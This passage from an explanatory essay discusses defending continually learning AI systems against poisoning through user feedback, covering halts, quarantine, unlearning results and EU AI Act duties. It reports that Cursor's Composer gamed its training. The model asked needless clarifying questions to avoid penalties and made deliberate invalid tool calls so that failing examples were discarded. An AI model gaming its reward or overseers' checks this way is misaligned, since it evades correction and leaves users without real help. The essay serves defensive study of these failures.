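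An operator can also permanently ignore feedback from accounts that helped cause a halt, so that attackers need new accounts for each one. If each account cost $1 (an invented price), causing three halts a week with a thousand new accounts each would cost $3,000 a week. That would discourage a prankster, though perhaps not a competitor. This method also requires the operator to identify the accounts correctly.

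Human review is still necessary because somebody has to find out whether a library really changed. But a group could trigger more alarms than staff can review, so the operator should decide beforehand what happens when the queue is full. Keeping learning frozen is the safer default if a good anchor is in service, because the harm from not learning then grows slowly. If the system resumed learning instead, attackers would only have to overwhelm the reviewers before sending the poison they really wanted it to learn.

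### Whether the system may learn from users when to stop

Two failures in the training of Cursor's Composer suggest that it would be a mistake for a system to learn its stopping rule from the same users who teach it everything else, although neither failure involved an attacker. Such a rule could in principle adapt as people's needs changed, and staff would not have to set thresholds by hand.

Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it never wrote could not lower its reward. Jackson and colleagues note that some of this caution was welcome, since a request can be ambiguous. But the incentive to ask remained, however often Composer asked.

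Invented numbers make the problem clearer. Say that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a chance p of being good then earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, so asking pays better whenever p is below 50%. If questions cost 0.4, editing pays whenever p is above 30%. With no such cost, an unnecessary question is always a safe way to avoid a loss. Attackers could make this worse. If they account for a share ε of the reactions and reject every edit, p falls to (1 − ε)p. For edits that honest users would accept 60% of the time, a share of 17% is enough to make asking the better choice.

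A stopped system, like one that asks a question instead of answering, makes no mistakes that users can punish. A rule for when to stop could therefore trigger far too often if it learned only from complaints about bad answers, but it might trigger too rarely if it also learned from complaints about stops. If 15% of alarms are real, the other 85% of stops seem pointless to users, and even after a justified stop they never see the harm it prevented. Honest users could thus train the rule to ignore real attacks, and hostile users could push it in either direction.

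Composer also exploited a rule about discarding data. It calls tools to do its work, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. A quarantine could create the same incentive. If data with some recognisable feature never reaches training, a model may learn to give its worst answers that feature. An operator should therefore check whether the model's behaviour makes its answers more likely to be quarantined.

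There is a case for giving users some role, since they can notice things that tests don't measure, as they did with the ChatGPT update that flattered them, and a threshold that nobody changes will eventually be wrong. But a system can use complaints to request a review, or even to start a quarantine, without learning its thresholds from them. In the safest arrangement, users' reports can make the system more cautious for a while, which does little harm, but they can't loosen a limit or end a halt. Staff can still adjust the limits, using trusted tasks and records of past false alarms. Hostile users may abuse the reports to cause quarantines, so the operator also needs to cap how much data a quarantine can remove before a person looks at it.

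### Finding and removing the poison

Before learning resumes, the operator has to find the poisoned data and undo what it did. One way to search is to start from a bad answer and work backwards with influence functions, which estimate how each training example contributed to it. If g is the gradient of the error on the bad answer, g_z the gradient of the error on training example z, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, then removing z from n examples changes the error on that answer by about

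(1/n) · gᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Influence functions estimate how much each training example helped or hurt a model. A strongly negative value means the model would have done better without the example. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses these estimates to trace poisoned data before removing its effects. The estimates are less reliable for large neural networks, and in a coordinated attack each vote may have too little influence to stand out. Adding up the estimates for groups of similar accounts might help.

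Once all the poison has been identified, the most dependable repair is to retrain the model without it. For a model that learns continually, this means returning to a checkpoint from before the attack and repeating the later updates with clean data. This is straightforward for a spam filter but less so for Composer, because Cursor's method needs fresh reactions to the version being trained, and the honest reactions in the later data were to answers from poisoned versions. At five hours per update, repeating 40 updates with fresh reactions would take more than eight days.

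Retraining also fails if the operator finds only part of the poison, because the poison left in the training data restores the backdoor (Schoepf and Foster, 2024). *Corrective Machine Unlearning* studies this situation, in which a developer knows just a small fraction of the corrupted data and would rather fix the model than interrupt service. The method Schoepf and Foster propose in *Potion* tries to remove the poison's whole effect using only the examples the operator has found. It lowers a model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

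Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data without full retraining. Companies are interested in it partly because privacy law lets people ask for their data to be deleted. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods under favourable conditions, with a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model used to classify film reviews. No method removed every kind of poison tested.

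The results depended heavily on the aim of the attack. For an attack that lowered the image classifier's accuracy in general, these were the accuracies after repair, in percent:

| Repair | 1.5% of data poisoned | 2.5% of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Train further on the clean data | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| Train only the last layers further | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| Reset the last layers and retrain them | 49.9 | 43.3 |
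| Reverse the training on the poisoned data | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Retrain without the poison | 89.2 | 89.2 |

Ordinary further training on clean data recovered 87% of the loss in the right-hand column. Three of the other repairs did more damage than the attack, and one reduced the model to guessing. Further training should therefore be the first thing to try against an availability attack, as long as the data really is clean and trusted tests confirm the improvement.

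The same further training usually failed against poison with a hidden effect, such as a wrong answer to one chosen image. To detect fainter traces, Pawelczyk and colleagues added secret random noise to some training images and measured whether the trained model still reacted to those images in the direction of the noise. After a perfect repair, this reaction would average zero, but it never disappeared completely. Most of the methods had appeared to work well on a standard privacy test, so an operator who relied on that test would have declared the model clean too soon.

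Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. Poison moves the weights further than the same amount of ordinary data, so undoing it takes more training steps. It may also move them in a direction that clean data doesn't affect. Suppose a model has two weights, and clean examples depend only on the first. If poison changes the second weight from 0 to 5, further training on clean examples won't change it back, because the errors on those examples don't depend on it. Clean training can more easily undo an attack on general accuracy, because such an attack has to cause errors on ordinary examples, and correcting those errors pushes the weights back.

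Success has varied in other studies too. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) found that unlearning reduced the harm from wrong labels, but no method could sufficiently reverse the harm from 10,000 of them. In the benchmark *MUBox* (2025), one method maintained the model's accuracy with 2,500 wrong labels but not with 5,000. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that a model that has unlearned clean data can still differ detectably from one that never saw that data. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than a modern coding assistant, and it is unclear whether the largest models would be easier or harder to repair.

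Attackers can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to make unlearning slow, then ask for it to be deleted. The unlearning method then has to fall back on retraining, which takes a lot of computing power. A company can limit this by handling deletion requests in batches, though privacy law restricts how long it may wait.

### What EU law requires

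The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for systems that keep learning, but only for high-risk ones. High-risk systems include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and safety components in products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant or chatbot is usually not considered high-risk.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the EU AI Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such feedback loops as one cause of a shift in the data, even without an attacker. Security measures must include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Robustness measures may include "backup or fail-safe plans", but the article doesn't oblige a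 company to keep an anchor version ready.

Article 15 is less clear about attackers with ordinary accounts. One sentence requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, but a user who votes dishonestly is authorised to vote. The article's separate mention of data poisoning probably covers such users, since it doesn't depend on who supplies the data.

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, the people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to detect anomalies, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The interruption must bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't require an automatic stop. For a model that learns from users, a button that ends service but lets training continue would also leave much of the danger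 in place.

The Act comes closest to requiring operating bounds in its rules on modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a company to have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes from continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the company determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. A company would therefore have good reason to write down how far its model may change. If poisoning took the model beyond those limits, the exemption would arguably no longer apply. The company must also monitor the system in use, which the European Commission's *Recital 155* calls key to dealing with risks from continued learning in time.

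None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation doesn't specify whether years of learning from users, without any change to the code, would count as a significant design change.
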